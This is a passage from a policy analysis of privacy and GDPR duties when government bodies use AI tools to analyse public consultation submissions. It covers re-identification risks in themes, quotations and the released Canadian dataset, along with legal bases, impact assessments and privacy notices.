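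The argument would be legally stronger if the department deleted the originals. It would then hold only a scrubbed file in a locked system, and could argue, like the research institute in the EDPB's example, that the file is extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows the people in it. None of the bodies above claims to have deleted the originals before the analysis.

### Where identity survives in the outputs

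Closed systems protect the input, but a consultation is meant to produce something that other people read. The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". In its live pilots, officials ended up with 749 of these, compared with 480 main themes. For each one, the tool identifies the response or responses it came from.

Margaret Ellery's submission could easily produce a theme that appears in only one response, such as "health workers who depend on the bus to reach patients". If the published report includes that phrase with the region beside it, people in Port Carrow can work out that she wrote it. Reviewers in the pilots removed some themes for being too specific. They were judging relevance to policy, but the same practice would protect people if someone told reviewers to look for identifying details.

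The optional setting that flags personal experiences and disability perspectives gathers the most revealing responses into a single list. An official needs that list to understand how a cut affects disabled passengers, but anyone trying to identify respondents would also start with it.

Explanations can also expose personal data. Consult generates a reason for each theme it assigns to a response. A reason such as "the respondent is a midwife who uses a wheelchair" would copy personal details into a new field, where they would remain even if the comment column were later scrubbed. The Department for Transport's tool gives users a similar justification for each theme. An organisation that shares only the results may therefore share personal details without having opened any responses.

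Breaking results down by group can also expose people. The department can extract separate themes for groups such as organisations and members of the public, and can show how common each theme is within a category. It also compared the tool's accuracy across demographic groups to check for bias, so it had to know which groups respondents belonged to. The tool does not put those characteristics in its prompts, but they are still in the dataset, and a table that splits one village's answers by disability could have only one person in a category.

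Quotations carry the greatest risk because they reproduce the writer's own words. The Department for Transport asks its report writers for quotations that represent the main views, which are usually less revealing than rare ones. In a 2025 consultation on the EU's AI law, the EU's AI Office said it would publish a summary based on aggregated data and quote nobody directly, according to the terms reproduced by Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group. But the same terms allowed the office to publish whole contributions and left individuals to ask for anonymisation. The Independent Water Commission's *Call for Evidence*, whose responses the Incubator later analysed with Consult, warned people that the commission might publish what they wrote without their names, and let them mark any part as confidential and give a reason.

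TfL limits its AI to sorting responses into categories that its analysts have already defined. This is a safeguard because the tool cannot create rare themes of its own, but it also means the tool cannot find problems that the analysts had not thought of.

### The Canadian data release

ISED's consultation on Canada's next AI strategy ran throughout October 2025. The department published its summary and the answers, and its *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* links to the dataset. The dataset's catalogue entry, ISED (2026), gives a publication date of 2 February 2026 and a sensitivity level of "unrestricted".

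Publishing the answers let people check the government's report. This was useful because officials had used AI to sort the answers and help write the report, and had copied some of the AI's output word for word. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used the published file to check the report, and its reporters found a more divided public than they felt the summary conveyed. The law professor Scassa argued in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that publishing data this way should become standard practice, because critics could test the government's account without a long information request. She did not discuss respondents' privacy.

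ISED does not say in its summary whether it removed personal details before release. Its pipeline "cleaned" the answers, which may mean only that it discarded blanks and nonsense. The department may have been careful to remove such details, so the following shows what can happen when a file like this is released, not what happened to any particular Canadian.

After release, the possible readers included every respondent's employer, colleagues and relatives, as well as anyone with a search agent. Each participant answered nearly six questions on average, so a person's combined answers reveal more than a typical 40-word transport response. Running an agent on all 11,300 participants would cost under $6,000 at Li's price and between about $11,000 and $45,000 at Lermen and colleagues' prices.

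The respondents were also easier to identify than bus passengers. Around 13 per cent described themselves as academics or researchers, which is about 1,500 people if that share holds for all respondents. In Wen and Li's tests, agents identified professors more often than any other group. Many academics would not mind being identified, since they say the same things in public. But 83 per cent of respondents answered as individuals, and some may have written about losing work to AI or about an employer's mistakes.

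The form also asked optional questions, and the totals in the ISED summary show that some groups are very small. Four respondents said they were under 18. Of the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, two (0.06 per cent) were in the Northwest Territories and about five were in Yukon. If the released file keeps these answers in the same row as the free text, someone in Yellowknife who knows that a colleague responded would have at most two rows to read. The catalogue entry's data dictionary, which would describe the columns, is empty.

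ISED cannot undo the release. By April 2026 another website had listed the dataset in its own catalogue, and nobody knows how many people have a copy. A respondent can ask ISED to delete a sentence from the portal, but that would not remove it from existing copies.

Publication changes the answer mainly because a deployer can't fix the anonymisation after release. If the file stays closed, the deployer can change its controls, rerun the scrubbing or delete the data when the risk grows. Once the file is public, the anonymisation has to hold for every row, even against future readers and tools. ISED could still have met Scassa's aim with a more limited release, by publishing the theme labels for each answer without the text and giving the text to researchers and journalists who agreed not to identify anyone.

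Public bodies can also end up publishing submissions without having planned to. NZTA warns that New Zealand's freedom of information law may require it to release submissions when the public interest outweighs the submitters' privacy interests. It also displays some comments as they arrive. On one map-based feedback site, NZTA tells people that it will show their comments but will not share their personal details. But the map location of a comment about a dangerous driveway may identify the household better than a name would.

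### Duties when submissions remain personal data

A deployer covered by the GDPR or its UK version is safest assuming that submissions remain personal data during the analysis. The resulting duties are manageable, and several of these public bodies already meet some of them.

**Legal basis.** Public bodies normally rely on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest. The Department for Transport and DSIT both do this. The Intellectual Property Office cites both this basis and its "legitimate interest", but the GDPR does not let public authorities use legitimate interests for their official tasks. A body relying on the public-task basis does not need respondents' consent to process their responses with an LLM, even if it accepts that the responses are personal data.

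**Sensitive data.** Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership, among other things, unless an exemption applies. Health data is common in consultations on hospitals, benefits and transport. A response that attacks a party's immigration policy clearly contains a political opinion, but it is debatable whether a view on bus timetables is one. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests published online in Lithuania, the CJEU held that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact.

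Explicit consent, one of the exemptions, would cover Margaret Ellery's account of her own disability, but she cannot consent for the patient or neighbour she mentions. Substantial public interest is usually a better fit, but it needs a basis in law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 provides one for the functions of government departments, normally on condition that the department keeps a policy document explaining how it complies. The notices of the Department for Transport, DSIT and the Intellectual Property Office give an Article 6 basis but mention no Article 9 exemption, though the three bodies may have recorded one elsewhere. The Department for Transport has the most reason to record one, because its tool can search specifically for disability perspectives.

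Article 28 of the UK GDPR requires a binding contract or other legal act under which the processor acts only on documented instructions, keeps the data secure and confidential, brings in other companies only with permission, and deletes or returns everything at the end. This also applies when one department processes data for another. The Incubator for AI describes itself as the processor for the departments that use Consult, and signs a memorandum of understanding or a service agreement with each. UK law accepts a memorandum between departments that cannot contract with each other. A deployer should check that the agreement also covers the company behind the model and any copies in logs, and should ask for a term like Talk London's 30-day limit on trial data.

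**Impact assessment.** Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, including large-scale use of health data. The Department for Transport has one for its tool and keeps it under review. For Consult, DSIT's data protection team advised that each department supplying data is responsible for the assessment, and that the Incubator provides the technical information. That division is right in law, because the department knows whether it is asking about food labels or injuries. It also means that ten departments may have reached different views of the same tool.

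The New Zealand Ministry of Transport assessed its pilot under New Zealand privacy law and rated the privacy impact as low because the pilot involved "little or no personal information". It had defined personal information too narrowly, as names and contact details, so nobody had to consider what the submissions described. An assessor should instead read a few hundred responses and record what is in them, who could recognise the writers, and how often the scrubbing fails.

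**Notices and rights.** When public bodies collect personal data, they must name the recipients, or at least the kinds of recipient, as the Single Resolution Board case confirmed. The Department for Transport names SmartSurvey, which runs its online forms, but not Google, though its notice dates from 2024 and individual consultations may add detail. TfL refers only to "the supplier". People described in a submission also have a right to be informed, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort, as it usually would for a passing mention of a bus driver.

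Respondents can ask for a copy of their data, and can object to processing that relies on the public-task basis, on grounds relating to their own situation. DSIT tells people that they can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, but doesn't mention the more relevant right to object to public-task processing. A body that has promised anonymity may offer no way to object at all, as the New Zealand ministry did.

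An accurate notice can be short. A council could write: "We delete the name and email address you type in the boxes. Your comments may still show who you are. Our staff will read some of them, and an AI tool supplied by a named company will read them all." It should also say whether it may quote or publish comments, and offer a box to refuse. Some respondents would then leave out details that officials need. Margaret Ellery, for example, might not mention that she is the only midwife. The council can reduce that loss by promising not to quote such details and keeping the promise when it writes the report.
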